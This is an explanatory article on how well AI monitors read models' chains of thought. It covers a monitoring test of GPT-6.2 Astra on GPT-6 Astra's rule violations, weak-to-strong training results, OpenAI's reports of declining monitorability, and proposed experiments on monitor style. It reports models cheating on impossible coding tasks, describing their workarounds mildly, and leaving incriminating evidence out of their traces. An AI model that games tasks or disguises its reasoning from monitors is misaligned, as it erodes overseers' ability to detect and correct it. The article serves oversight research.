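Exame reports that in a monitoring test by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed simulated records in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The institute warns that models from one family may have similar blind spots.

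The cause of this striking drop is unknown, and OpenAI's account of the test neither explains it nor gives the number of records. The extra text may have distracted the monitor or given it plausible excuses, and either could happen with a monitor from another family. A second monitor from another developer would have helped to separate these explanations, but OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

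### Similarity when one model trains another

Similarity between models also limits what one can learn from another. Goel and colleagues studied "weak-to-strong" training, in which a larger student model learns from the answers of a smaller supervisor already trained for the task. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 language tasks.

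| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Smaller supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's answers | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

The student gained less on tasks where its errors were more similar to the supervisor's (correlation −0.85). Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35.

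Such gains may arise because the supervisor's answers bring out knowledge the student already has. Goel and colleagues add that the supervisor can also pass on knowledge the student lacks. They looked at test questions that the supervisor answered correctly but the student got wrong when trained on correct answers. When trained on the supervisor's answers instead, the student got 42.2% of these right. Some of that success may be chance, since a second student trained on correct answers would also get some of them right.

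The supervisors provided only answers, not reasoning traces, so these experiments don't show what happens in distillation. They do suggest that uniformity among models has a drawback that wouldn't show up in a single model's accuracy. If students of one teacher come to make the same errors, they will learn less from one another, and using one to label training data for another may reinforce those errors.

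### Monitorability in current models

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a fall in monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its trace. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their traces, although its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

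OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test for monitors. In the first, the researchers change the model's situation, such as by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer. In the second, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions. In the third, it has to predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no negative cases.

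Monitors that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the overall gap came from Astra's shorter traces, which more often left out the evidence or were nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, but it remained in two of the test settings. In those settings, the researchers' change had influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of that change.

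The monitor also made some errors because it reacted to wording, which is consistent with the argument about misleading styles. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra described its workarounds in milder terms than Sol did, and the monitor was less likely to count Astra's as cheating. The monitor also wrongly flagged some of Sol's honest traces because they mentioned shortcuts Sol had tried and then undone.

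The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, so it read its own model's traces in half of the comparison and another model's in the rest. Familiarity could have helped it with Sol's traces, and shared blind spots could have hurt it. Without a second monitor, the scores can't show which effect was larger. Neither effect would explain why Astra's traces were nearly empty, which left little for any monitor to read.

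None of this is evidence that Astra uses fewer strategies or writes more like other models, because its short traces could still be varied. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra links the decline to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation as well as to greater ability. Earlier OpenAI work found that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so developers have a financial reason to prefer short traces.

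RLVR can also help oversight. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, from March 2026, describes tests of whether models can follow instructions about how to write their traces. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't control its trace would presumably struggle to disguise its reasoning. This control fell more than tenfold during RLVR. But OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol, so reasoning models do not always score low.

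OpenAI tries to keep automated graders from reading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, so that models aren't rewarded for traces that merely look good. In some training runs for recent models, graders read it anyway. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that these lapses did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. Keeping graders away from the trace removes direct pressure on its style, but it doesn't preserve variety, since strategy coverage fell in the GRPO experiments even though the reward depended only on the final answer.

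Monitorability now plays a part in OpenAI's decisions about training and release. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. However, the trend has not clearly reversed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that chain-of-thought monitoring was weaker for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

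Further training may restore some of the information a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that makes traces more predictive of a model's behaviour without using a monitor's verdicts as feedback. It worked on models that the researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor. It is not yet known whether the method would help with problems that arise naturally, or with monitors other than those tested.

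### Testing monitors on familiar and unfamiliar styles

None of these studies varies the range of reasoning styles and measures how a monitor's accuracy changes. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) comes closest. It uses three monitors to compare three models before and after fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, reinforcement learning and on-policy self-distillation. Two of the models and one of the monitors belong to the Qwen family, so only some of the model-monitor pairs share a family. But the training is meant to make traces easier to monitor, and the study does not control how similar the models' styles are.

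Researchers could isolate the effect of style by training copies of one base model on traces from two teachers, A and B. They would then train one monitor on labelled traces from A's students and another on labelled traces from B's. Each monitor would read new traces from both groups and judge, for example, whether a hint had changed the answer. The results might look like this, with invented scores.

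| | Traces from A's students | Traces from B's students |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor trained on A's style | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Monitor trained on B's style | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The average score is 0.725 when the styles match and 0.575 when they don't, so familiarity would raise the score by 0.15. If scores were lower when the styles matched, the likely reason would be that a monitor accepts reasoning in a familiar style too readily.

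The two groups of traces would need similar lengths, because length had a large effect on the Astra results. The students would also need to be about equally accurate and equally influenced by the hints. Rewriting A's traces in B's style, without changing the steps, would show whether the monitors were responding to wording or to methods.

A further experiment would test whether training on a wider range of styles helps. One monitor would be trained on 10,000 traces from a single teacher's students and another on 10,000 traces from four teachers' students, and both would be tested on traces from a fifth teacher's students. The single-teacher monitor might do better on traces from its own teacher's students and worse on the new ones. Repeating the test with monitors built on a different base model would show how much of any failure came from sharing a base model with the students, which training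 on more styles might not fix.

OpenAI has already released datasets and code from its monitorability tests, although some of the tests depend on private data. Researchers can run the public tests with monitors from several model families. They can also have a monitor unrelated to either Astra model read the traces of both, a comparison missing from the Astra results.
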